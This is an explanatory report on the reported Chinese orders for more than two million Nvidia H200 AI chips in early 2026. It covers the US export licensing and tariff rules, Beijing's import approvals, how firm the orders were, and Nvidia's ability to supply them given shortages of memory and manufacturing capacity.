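# Chinese orders for more than two million Nvidia H200 chips in early 2026

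## What is the H200, and whose permission did a sale to China need?

The H200 is a data-centre chip for artificial intelligence (AI) that the US company Nvidia designs and the contract manufacturer TSMC makes in Taiwan. On 31 December 2025, Reuters reported, in an article carried by BNN Bloomberg, that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. The companies placed these orders before Nvidia had the US export licence it legally needed to ship any H200s to China, and before Beijing had approved any shipments.

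### What the chip does

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and nearly all the work of using it is multiplication and addition with those numbers. During training, thousands of chips set the weights by running huge amounts of text or images through the model, repeatedly measuring how far its output is from the desired one and adjusting the weights slightly. Running the finished model, called inference, applies the weights to a user's request without changing them. Chips like the H200 suit both jobs because they do many multiplications at once.

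A chip's performance depends on how fast the weights reach its arithmetic units from memory, as well as on how fast it does arithmetic. Nvidia lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200 and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes, and the chip must read nearly all of it to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) for a single user. At 4.8 terabytes per second, one reading takes about 15 milliseconds, which limits that user to about 68 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. Serving many users together lets them share each reading, but every open conversation takes up memory of its own, so the amount of memory also matters.

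Buyers usually get H200s in modules, each a board of eight chips. Links between the chips carry 900 gigabytes per second per chip. This speed matters most in training, where the job is too large for a single chip.

US export rules rate a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers).

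Datasheets already count one multiply-and-add as two operations, so TPP is the datasheet's speed multiplied by the bit length. Nvidia's datasheet gives 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the weights, and the export measure ignores it. Lenovo Press, the server maker Lenovo's product documentation, also gives the speed without sparsity, 1,979 trillion, which multiplied by 8 makes a TPP of about 15,832. Using the larger figure would double the TPP and make the H200 wrongly appear far too powerful for the rules described below.

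### Between the H20 and Blackwell

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. So do the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under earlier US export limits, and the GH200, which joins a Hopper AI chip to Nvidia's Grace processor. Some of the reported stock of 700,000 consisted of GH200s. The next generation, Blackwell, was Nvidia's best in late 2025, so the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the H200 Nvidia's second-best AI chip. That ranking was out of date by August 2026, when Nvidia (2026) reported in its quarterly filing that the generation after Blackwell, Vera Rubin, had begun production shipments.

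Reuters reported that the H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) likewise describes the H20 as an estimated six times less powerful. Neither specifies what was measured, which can change the answer a lot. In Nvidia's own comparison with the H100, an earlier Hopper chip, the H200 has 1.4 times the memory bandwidth and nearly double the memory. It ran one large model, GPT-3, 1.6 times as fast and another, Llama 2, 1.9 times as fast. In the Llama test, the H200 handled 32 requests at a time and the H100 handled eight. The ratios between the H200 and the H20 vary even more, because Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed far more than its memory bandwidth. Six times is a fair guide for heavy arithmetic such as training, but it overstates the gain for work limited mostly by memory bandwidth.

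Chinese buyers still had reason to want the H200. By the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers had products that rivalled the H20 but none equivalent to the H200, according to Reuters.

### How the H200 came to be on offer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, has issued several rounds of rules since 2022 to keep advanced chips from China, as the law firm Covington (2026) recounts. Nvidia used the H20 to continue selling there, but in 2025 the US and Chinese governments stopped those sales in turn.

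On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China now needed a licence. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the notice, could not ship a further $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025). Three months later the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*). Licences followed in August, but Beijing kept the chips out. Nvidia took in about $60 million under those licences, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report of February 2026. That is a little over one percent of the $4.6 billion it had made from H20s in part of one quarter before the controls.

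On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the much stronger H200, with 25 percent going to the United States. The announcement did not change export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security did that with a rule released on 13 January 2026. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controls should evolve with technology and that H200 sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Many in Congress disagreed. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would require the administration to notify Congress 30 days before issuing such a licence.

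### The route of one chip

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, a short flight from China, but under the January arrangements a chip sold to a Chinese internet company has to cross the Pacific twice before it reaches the buyer.

The detour results from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS reviewed license applications for such chips under a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refused them by default. The new rule introduced case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States, so an application to send a chip straight from Taiwan to China still faced the presumption of denial. The rule also requires an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States to test every shipment there before export.

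The chip is subject to a tariff when Nvidia imports it into the United States. President Trump's proclamation of 14 January, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) in the Federal Register, put a 25 percent duty on a narrow class of chips. It exempts chips for use in US data centres, for repairs and research in the United States, and for several other domestic purposes, but none of the exemptions covers a chip bound for China. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund of duty on imported goods that are later exported. Mayer Brown interprets the tariff as a way to collect the 25 percent that Trump had announced in December. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money on import.

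The H200 falls within the technical limits of both documents:

| | H200 | Tariff applies between | Case-by-case review applies below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 15,832 | 14,000 and 17,500 | 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,800 | 4,500 and 5,000 | 6,500 |

Reuters' sources put the price for Chinese customers at around $27,000 a chip. If customs valued the chip at that price, the duty would be $6,750. Nvidia reported in August that it had not been able to pass any of the tariff on to customers and did not expect to, so the cost came out of its margin.

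The laboratory then checks that the chip's TPP, memory and bandwidths do not exceed what Nvidia declared in its licence application. It must have no financial stake in the seller or the buyer, and it can test a sample from each batch rather than every chip.

To apply for a licence, Nvidia must also certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order or divert manufacturing capacity from chips for US users, and that exports to China and Macau stay within 50 percent of US shipments of the same chip. It must confirm that the buyer is not a military or military-intelligence user, describe how the buyer guards the building and screens its own customers, and name any customers in China, Russia and five other countries who will use the chips remotely. A complete application qualifies only for review, and BIS and other agencies can still refuse it. BIS can also withdraw a laboratory's qualification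 at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for every exporter using that laboratory until it finds another.

A US licence allows Nvidia to export the H200, but it doesn't oblige China to let the chip in. As of mid-January, Chinese customs had temporarily stopped clearing H200s, according to press reports cited by Mayer Brown. Covington warned that Chinese regulators might block many of the exports that US regulators had licensed. When Nvidia filed its annual report in February, it had just received its first H200 licence, for small amounts to specific customers. It wrote in the report that it did not yet know whether China would allow any imports.

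Either government could therefore block a sale. The US could do so before the chip left the country. A Chinese refusal came later and cost Nvidia more, because the company had already paid for the manufacture, the tariff and the test.

### Order, licence, import approval, delivery

News reports in 2026 gave many figures for "H200s to China", and they often counted different things.

The figure of two million counts chips ordered, and a company could place an order before it had the approvals to receive any chips. Every buyer was in that position at the end of December 2025. Trump had announced that the United States would allow sales, but Nvidia did not yet have an H200 licence and Beijing had not approved any shipments.

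A BIS licence permits Nvidia to export up to a set number of chips to a particular customer, but Nvidia may ship far fewer. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*), although the United States had by then approved sales to about ten Chinese firms. Nvidia likewise reported in its August filing that it had made "a fraction of the allowed shipments".

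Import approval is Beijing's permission to bring chips into mainland China, and it can cover far fewer chips than the US licence. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that each company's US allowance was thought to be as many as 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Delivery means that the chip has reached the customer in mainland China. Deliveries are hard to count because chips can sit for months in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. About 600,000 H200s were there in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. A tally that includes Hong Kong, like Kessler's, would count such chips, while a tally of deliveries would not.

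Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter. This revenue may cover more than one product, and it does not show how many of the chips had entered the mainland.

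## Who ordered two million chips, and how firm were the orders?

The figure of two million came from two people whom Reuters did not name. For the 31 December story in BNN Bloomberg, Reuters spoke to five people about private discussions and kept all of them anonymous. It did indicate how many of them stood behind most of the claims:

| Claim | Reuters' sources |
|---|---|
| Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, and Nvidia had 700,000 units in stock | Two people |
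| Major Chinese internet companies had placed the bulk of the orders | Two people |
| An eight-chip module would cost around 1.5 million yuan, and prices would vary with the volume and the customer | Two people |
| Nvidia had asked TSMC to start making more H200s, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2026 | A third person |
| About 100,000 of the units in stock were GH200s, and Nvidia would offer Chinese customers both kinds | One person |
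| A single chip would cost around $27,000 | "The sources", without a number |

Reuters did not say where any of the five sources worked, which makes the total hard to judge. An employee of one Chinese buyer would know that company's order but not everyone else's. The two people who gave the total also knew the size of Nvidia's stock, and Nvidia was the company most likely to have both numbers. They may therefore have been in a position to know the total, or they may have heard the figures from Nvidia's sales staff, who had some reason to let customers believe that demand was high. Earlier in December, Nvidia had briefed Chinese clients on supply and told them it was considering more production after orders exceeded its output, according to *Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output due to robust China demand*, another Reuters report, available on LexisNexis.

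Nvidia neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of two million. It told Reuters that it continuously manages its supply chain and that licensed sales to China would not affect its supply to American customers. TSMC declined to comment, and China's industry ministry did not immediately reply. Nvidia publicly disputed two other Reuters stories about the H200 in January, so its not disputing this figure is slight evidence that the figure is right. However, its chief executive said at the end of January that the company had no Chinese orders.

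The number soon appeared regularly in coverage of the H200. Reuters repeated it on 8 January, in The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*, and again on 28 January, in TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Neither article cited a new source for it, so the repetition adds no evidence.

### What two million chips would have cost

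At $27,000 each, two million chips cost $54 billion. The module price gives about the same total. Two million chips fill 250,000 eight-chip modules, which at 1.5 million yuan each cost 375 billion yuan, or about $54 billion at that day's exchange rate of just under seven yuan to the dollar. The match does not confirm the price, because the module price works out to 187,500 yuan per chip, which is just $27,000 converted to yuan.

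Nvidia had given its customers only a rough price. The Financial Times put the price lower, at around $20,000 for each H200 in a planned ByteDance order, according to TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly to Boost 2026 AI Spend to $23B*. At that price, two million chips would cost about $40 billion.

Either sum is large for this market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said that AI chips in China could generate $50 billion in the coming years, according to Bloomberg's *China to approve Nvidia H200 chip purchases as soon as 1Q*. If Huang meant a total rather than a yearly rate, Chinese companies had ordered more than that in a single year, all in one older line of chips.

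### Why buyers wanted the H200

Reuters' sources said Chinese internet companies found the price attractive, and a comparison with the H20 shows why. An H20 module had sold for around 1.2 million yuan before Beijing blocked the chip, and an H200 module cost 25 percent more. At the sixfold performance that Reuters reported, a buyer paid about 250,000 yuan for as much computing as had previously cost 1.2 million. Buyers saved nothing on work limited purely by memory bandwidth, because the H200 has only about 20 percent more bandwidth than the H20 for 25 percent more money.

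Some buyers were already paying more than Nvidia's price on the grey market, where resellers supply chips without Nvidia's authorisation. An H200 module cost over 1.75 million yuan there, and Nvidia's price was roughly 15 percent lower. The grey-market price is useful evidence of demand because buyers were paying it while official sales were still blocked. It does not show how many modules they bought, and prices can be high even in a small market.

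Chinese chips were a weaker substitute for the H200. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak Capital Partners, told Reuters in December that the H200 had about two to three times the computing performance of the most advanced Chinese accelerators. Reuters reported in January that Huawei's Ascend 910C and similar processors still lagged behind the H200 for large-scale training of advanced models. A company could run some inference on Chinese chips and still want Nvidia's for training.

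Companies with enough money could also get around the export rules by renting computers abroad. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance was spending billions on leases in overseas data centres, where it could legally use Nvidia's best chips. The H200 therefore mattered most for computing that companies wanted to do inside China, and for companies that could not afford capacity abroad.

### Adding up the buyers

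Reuters did not name any of the companies that ordered the two million chips or say how many each ordered. Other reports give figures for some of the likely buyers.

The most detailed figures are for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The South China Morning Post reported, on the same day as the Reuters story, that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026, up from roughly 85 billion in 2025, if it could buy H200s in China. Rajan, writing for Reuters, noted that the agency could not immediately verify the report, and the American Bazaar added that the budget was subject to change. At 1.5 million yuan a module, ByteDance could buy about 66,700 modules, or 533,000 chips, if it bought no other Nvidia products that year. That would be a little over a quarter of the two million.

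The Financial Times gave a more cautious account of ByteDance's plans in December. It reported that the company expected to invest 160 billion yuan in 2026, including 85 billion for AI processors of all makes. Its preliminary order was for 20,000 H200s, worth about $400 million. People familiar with the plans said ByteDance could raise its spending sharply if it had unrestricted access to the chip. The two newspapers may have been describing different cases, since the 100 billion yuan depended on H200 sales going ahead, but 20,000 chips is still far fewer than half a million.

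In May 2026, ByteDance was discussing capital spending of as much as $70 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). That is about three times the 160 billion yuan budgeted in December. Some of the money was for data centres and other infrastructure, but the December budgets are still a poor guide to the most ByteDance could have afforded.

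Bloomberg reported in early January that Alibaba and ByteDance had each privately told Nvidia they were interested in ordering more than 200,000 H200s, according to one person familiar with the matter. Together that is over 400,000, a fifth of the Reuters total.

Reuters' sources attributed "the bulk" of the orders to major internet companies. If that means more than half, those companies ordered over a million chips. With Alibaba and ByteDance at 200,000 each, Tencent and the rest would have needed to order another 600,000. If ByteDance instead spent its whole 100 billion yuan on H200s, Tencent and the rest would have needed about 270,000, which a group of large companies could plausibly have ordered. Smaller buyers would still have had to order up to a million chips between them.

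A different figure appeared in mid-January. Two people told the Financial Times that Nvidia had expected more than one million orders from Chinese clients, according to Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026). Someone who knew of orders for two million would be unlikely to describe them as "more than 1 million", though the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. Nvidia could also have received requests for two million and expected only half of them to become sales.

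The last figure comes from July, when the news site The Information reported that Beijing might let companies buy fewer than 200,000 H200s. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) quotes the site's description of that amount as "less than half what the companies requested early this year". If Beijing allowed close to 200,000, this most naturally means that the companies had requested somewhat over 400,000. The wording sets only a minimum, so a request for two million would also fit, but a reporter would be unlikely to describe a tenth of the request as "less than half".

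| Report | What it measured | Chips | Share of two million |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, relaying the Financial Times, December | ByteDance's preliminary order | 20,000 | 1% |
| Rajan, relaying the South China Morning Post, December | ByteDance's Nvidia budget, if spent only on H200s | about 533,000 | 27% |
| Bloomberg, January | Interest from Alibaba and ByteDance | over 400,000 | over 20% |
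| Report, relaying the Financial Times, January | Orders Nvidia had expected from China | over 1,000,000 | over 50% |
| Trivium China, quoting The Information, July | Requests by companies in early 2026 | probably somewhat over 400,000 | probably over 20% |

None of these figures refutes the two million, because each covers fewer companies or a different stage of buying. The July figure may cover only the few large AI companies that Beijing meant to supply. It may also reflect what companies told Beijing, while the Reuters figure reflected what they had told Nvidia. Under the July plan, a company had to tell officials how many chips it needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials who wanted companies to buy Chinese chips would not welcome a large number, so a company may well have asked Beijing for fewer than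 it had discussed with Nvidia. This is a guess that no source reports, but the gap between 400,000 and two million is hard to explain without something like it.

### Purchases, requests or places in a queue

"Order" can mean a signed purchase order, which commits the buyer to a quantity and a price. Salespeople and reporters also use the word for a quantity that a customer has asked a supplier to set aside, or has only said it would like. Evidence from the weeks around the Reuters story suggests that most of the two million chips were ordered only in this looser sense.

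Nvidia's own sales plan is the best evidence of how firm the orders were. In December it told Chinese clients that it would fill initial orders from stock, shipping 5,000 to 10,000 modules, or 40,000 to 80,000 chips. It would then add production capacity and open orders for that capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to one of the sources in LexisNexis' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, also a Reuters report. Nvidia had 700,000 chips in stock, so it would have had to make at least 1.3 million more to supply two million. If the source was right, customers could not yet place formal orders for those additional chips when Reuters published its story.

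Huang also spoke of purchase orders as something still to come. At a press conference in Las Vegas on 6 January, he called Chinese demand "quite high" but did not expect Beijing to announce its approval of the chip. He said the orders themselves would signal approval. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO says purchase orders not formal declaration will signal Chinese approval* quotes him as saying, "If the purchase orders come, it's because they're able to place purchase orders." He declined to give volume targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H200 demand in China is 'very high'*.

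In early January, Beijing asked some technology companies to pause their H200 orders while regulators decided how many Chinese chips each buyer would also have to take. Regulators did not clear Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to discuss specifics, such as the amounts they would need, until around 23 January, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). So three of the most likely large buyers were still preparing their orders more than three weeks after the Reuters story.

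On 29 January, Huang said on arriving in Taipei that Nvidia had not yet received any H200 orders from customers in China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026). Reporters had asked him about the previous day's Reuters report that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 chips by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Huang called the report "fake news". Taken literally, his statement that Nvidia had received no orders also contradicts the claim that Chinese customers had ordered more than two million chips.

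Bloomberg reported a weaker version of the same remarks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says China hasn't approved H200 imports yet* relays Bloomberg's account that Huang had met customers and officials in China and "no new orders" had resulted. That would not rule out orders from before the trip. Huang also had a reason to be careful, because Beijing was still deciding and boasting of huge Chinese orders could have embarrassed the officials whose approval Nvidia needed.

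By 17 March, Huang was telling reporters in California that Nvidia had "received purchase orders from many customers" and was restarting production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). He did not give a number.

These statements are consistent if Huang was counting formal purchase orders and Reuters' sources were counting everything customers had asked for. The two million would then be the demand Chinese companies had described to Nvidia by December, and formal orders would have arrived between the end of January and the middle of March. It is much less likely that Chinese companies had placed binding orders for two million chips in December and Nvidia's chief executive denied having any a month later.

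### The dispute over payment

Reuters reported on 8 January, citing two people briefed on the matter, that Nvidia was requiring Chinese customers to pay in full when they ordered and would not let them cancel, get a refund or change the configuration afterwards. An order paid for on these terms would be firm. One of the two people said that in special circumstances a customer could offer commercial insurance or assets as collateral instead of cash. Nvidia had asked Chinese clients for advance payment before, this person said, but had sometimes accepted a deposit.

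Such terms would have moved the risk of a Chinese refusal from Nvidia to its customers. If Beijing blocked the chips, the customer would have paid for hardware it could not import. Nvidia had good reason to want this after its losses on the H20 in 2025.

Nvidia had not replied to Reuters when the story appeared. Five days later, a spokesperson said the company did not require upfront payment for H200s and "would never require customers to pay for products they do not receive", according to Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026). Around the same time, The Information reported that some Chinese server makers had already placed non-refundable orders. Nvidia disputed that too, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

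Nvidia could have kept the quoted promise while taking payment in advance, as long as it returned the money when it could not deliver. But Nvidia also said outright that it did not require upfront payment. Both accounts could still be true if the strict terms came from an intermediary, such as a server maker. Chinese companies often get Nvidia hardware through intermediaries, and one worried about being left with unsold chips could have demanded full payment from its customers. Neither Reuters nor Nvidia has said that this happened. Alternatively, Nvidia may have changed its terms between the two dates.

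Whoever was right, customers are very unlikely to have paid for two million chips. Full payment would have come to 375 billion yuan, more than twice the total ByteDance then planned to invest in 2026. Companies would have had to pay it before either government had approved any shipments. The reported terms could have applied to a much smaller number of formal orders.

Later events also suggest that most buyers were free to back out. By May Nvidia had delivered no H200s to the ten or so Chinese companies with US clearance, and those companies had reportedly pulled back, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. A company that had made a full, non-refundable payment would have had little to gain by pulling back.

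### Did companies ask for more than they needed?

Buyers tend to order too much when a product is scarce and they lose nothing by asking for more. Suppose a company needs 50,000 chips and expects Nvidia to divide its 700,000 in proportion to orders totalling two million. Each customer would get 35 percent of its order, so the company has to order about 143,000 to receive 50,000. If its competitors also inflate their orders, the percentage falls, and each company has a reason to raise its order again. The total can end up far above what the buyers intend to use.

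Several of the conditions for this were present in December 2025. Reuters reported that Chinese clients were very concerned about supply and had contacted Nvidia to ask about it. They knew that Nvidia was making very few H200s and was competing with Google and others for TSMC's limited capacity. Prices varied with volume, so a company could hope to get a better price by naming a larger quantity. Companies also had a reason to buy early, because the US and Chinese governments had each stopped sales of the H20 within a few months of each other.

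The pause in early January was meant partly to keep companies from stockpiling H200s before Beijing had settled its conditions, according to The Information, as cited by The Decoder. This suggests that Chinese officials feared hoarding, but no source reports that a particular company inflated its order or that Nvidia planned to allocate chips in proportion to orders.

Under the payment terms that Reuters described, a customer that ordered 100,000 chips more than it needed would have tied up $2.7 billion with no way to get it back. If Nvidia's denial of those terms was accurate, asking for the extra chips would have cost almost nothing. Huang's remarks about purchase orders suggest that in December most customers had not yet reached the stage where either set of terms would apply, so they could ask for a large number without risk.

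The total may also count some chips twice. ByteDance might tell Nvidia that it wants 100,000 H200s, while a server maker hoping to build ByteDance's machines asks for the same 100,000. If Nvidia's staff added up all the enquiries, they would count 200,000 chips when ByteDance wanted only 100,000. Again, this is inferred from how companies buy the chips, and nobody has reported that it happened. A list of orders by company would settle the question, but Reuters' sources did not provide one.

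Real demand was still high, and two million chips was not an absurd number for China's internet industry. A single data centre can hold more than 400,000 Blackwell chips, according to the July Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, so two million of the weaker H200s would have filled about five sites of that size. Chiou said in December that Chinese demand for AI computing exceeded what local chipmakers could produce, and had seen cloud providers and other companies "aggressively placing large orders" while lobbying Beijing to relax its restrictions. By July the shortage of computing power had helped persuade Beijing to consider letting some H200s in, according to The Information. Chinese companies could probably have used most of the two million chips in time, but it is much more doubtful that they would have paid $54 billion for them in 2026, given that the largest known buyer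 had budgeted for about a quarter of that.

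## Could Nvidia have supplied two million H200s?

At the end of 2025 Nvidia had only about a third of the chips that Chinese companies had ordered. It would have had to make the rest, using factory capacity and memory that its newer chips also needed.

### What was in stock

The reported stock of 700,000 chips covered at most 35 percent of the orders, so Nvidia would have had to make at least 1.3 million more. About 100,000 of the chips in stock were GH200s, according to BNN Bloomberg, and GH200s cannot go into eight-chip modules. That left about 600,000 chips, or 30 percent of the orders, for companies that wanted modules, enough for 75,000 modules.

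Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 chips from this stock before mid-February as a first delivery, equal to 2 to 4 percent of the orders. It had nearly nine times that upper figure on hand, so a shortage does not explain the size of the shipment. A more likely reason is that neither government had cleared the sales. One source in LexisNexis called the whole plan "contingent on government approval".

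Nvidia had so many H200s left because most customers had moved on to Blackwell. According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study of chip supply by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, combined quarterly sales of the H100 and H200 peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. They fell to 127,000 a year later and to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, Nvidia would have needed more than seven years to sell 700,000 chips, so Chinese buyers were by far its best chance of clearing the stock.

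IFP also estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s worldwide between the chip's release in 2024 and the end of 2025. Chinese companies had ordered about that many for a single year.

### From wafer to finished chip

Making another 1.3 million H200s required three things that were scarce in 2026: processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

TSMC makes the processor on discs of silicon called wafers, using a version of its 4-nanometre process that it adapted for Nvidia. The term "4-nanometre" names a generation of technology and no longer measures any part of the chip. Machines build the circuits on the wafer layer by layer, and TSMC then cuts the wafer into separate processors, called dies.

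The H200's high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, comes from other companies, and the only large suppliers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Each H200 has six stacks of HBM, and each stack consists of eight thin memory dies connected by copper-filled vertical channels that carry data between them. For 1.3 million H200s, Nvidia would have needed 7.8 million stacks containing about 62 million memory dies.

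Packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and the six memory stacks sit side by side on a thin piece of silicon with fine wiring. The H200's high memory bandwidth depends on these short, dense connections. According to industry sources cited by IFP, the US company Amkor did most of the packaging for the China-bound H200s, under an agreement to use TSMC's technology. Other suppliers make the circuit boards that carry the finished chips.

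A shortage of any one of these parts delays the whole chip. If Nvidia has plenty of processors but too few memory stacks, it can't use the extra processors until it gets more stacks.

All of this takes months, and customers reserve capacity much earlier. IFP found that large customers start talking to TSMC about its advanced production lines two to three years ahead and negotiate memory supplies six to twelve months ahead. Nvidia had some flexibility because it could decide later which of its products to make with its reserved capacity. In March 2026 the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn reported that Nvidia could restore or expand H200 supply within about three months, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026).

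### What Blackwell and Rubin needed too

Nvidia had largely wound down Hopper production by then to concentrate on Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*. To make H200s in large numbers again, it would have had to take capacity from Blackwell and Rubin, the AI chip of the Vera Rubin generation, or compete with other chip companies to buy more. The table combines IFP's comparison of the chips with the manufacturing processes given in SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. The B200 is a widely sold Blackwell chip.

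| | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 4N (4-nanometre) | 4NP (4-nanometre) | 3NP (3-nanometre) |
| Memory | Six stacks of HBM3e, eight dies high | Eight stacks of the same HBM3e | HBM4, the next generation |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L | CoWoS-L |

The most direct competition is over memory. The H200 and B200 use the same HBM3e stacks, so Nvidia can move a stack from one chip to the other without asking its suppliers to change anything. Rubin's HBM4 is a different part, but SK Hynix and Micron make the memory dies for both generations with the same processes. Together, those two companies have close to 80 percent of the HBM market.

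TSMC can switch a processor line between the H200's process and the B200's by adjusting settings such as temperature and pressure. Switching to Rubin's 3-nanometre process takes more work, although TSMC has said that 85 to 90 percent of the tools are shared. TSMC was already converting some older lines to 3 nanometres, and a long run of H200s could have delayed that. The two kinds of packaging use the same cutting and bonding equipment, but TSMC cannot switch freely between them because the silicon layer beneath the chips differs.

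IFP collected evidence of shortages in wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times what the company could make. Industry sources expected TSMC's 5-nanometre lines, which include the H200's process, to run at full capacity through at least the first half of 2026. All three HBM suppliers had sold their output through 2026, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of customers' demand for memory. TSMC's packaging capacity was sold out into 2026, and Nvidia had reserved more than half of that year's expected output.

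This evidence is strongest for memory, where the H200 and B200 need the same part. Wei's threefold shortage was in TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which the H200 does not use, so it affects the H200 only through the shared tools. TrendForce expected AI chips to take 36 percent of 3-nanometre capacity in 2026, while IFP cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of roughly 60 percent. Packaging may have been less of a problem for the H200 than for other chips because Amkor could do some of it, but IFP did not know how much capacity Amkor had.

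Memory remained scarce after IFP published its study in March. In August, Nvidia described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) and said prices had risen more than it expected.

### Would US customers have lost chips?

In December 2025, Nvidia told Reuters, which had asked about the Chinese orders, that licensed H200 sales would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States". The January export rule made a similar promise a licence condition but included no method for checking it. IFP proposed a method that treats chips already in stock separately from chips still to be made.

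IFP counted the export of chips in stock as a diversion if even one US customer would have bought them at the price offered to China. The collapse in Hopper sales suggested that few US customers wanted to buy H200s, but the typical hourly rental price rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 during 2025, so demand for chips already installed was still strong. US online prices of $30,000 to $34,000 were above the $27,000 quoted to Chinese customers, though some buyers could reportedly get an H200 for as little as $17,000 to $19,000. IFP judged the public evidence of diversion from stock to be weak and recommended that BIS ask Nvidia for its private order and price data.

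According to IFP, making new H200s would reduce the supply of chips for US customers if the H200 shared at least one input with those chips, that input was scarce, and US customers would likely have used the share that went to the H200. IFP found that all three conditions very probably held in 2026. About three-quarters of the world's AI computing power was in the United States, and US cloud companies were already short of chips. Nvidia's promise is therefore believable for the first 700,000 chips but hard to believe for the other 1.3 million.

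IFP estimated the possible loss from the number of memory stacks in each chip:

B200s lost per H200 made = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

It then compared the chips' speeds at 8 bits, without sparsity. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion:

Computing power lost ÷ computing power gained = (0.75 × 4,500) ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

Making 1.3 million H200s would therefore have meant making up to 975,000 fewer B200s, more than a quarter of the 3.6 million Blackwells that customers reportedly had on order in late 2025. China would have gained computing power equal to 1.3 million H200s, while Nvidia's other customers would have lost the equivalent of about 2.2 million.

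These figures are maximums because IFP assumed that memory suppliers could not make any more HBM3e and that memory limited B200 production. If processor wafers were the limit instead, the loss would be smaller. A B200 contains two large processor dies and an H200 contains one of about the same size, so each H200 would displace roughly half a B200. The ratio of computing power lost to computing power gained would fall from 1.7 to about 1.1.

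The calculation also assigns every lost B200 to the United States. If a quarter of them would have gone to other countries, in line with the share of AI computing power located outside the United States, the US loss would be about 1.3 times China's gain if memory limits production, and slightly less than China's gain if wafers do. IFP's conclusion that the United States loses more computing power than China gains therefore depends heavily on memory being the scarcest part. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports that assumption, but even if it is wrong, US customers would still have lost many chips.

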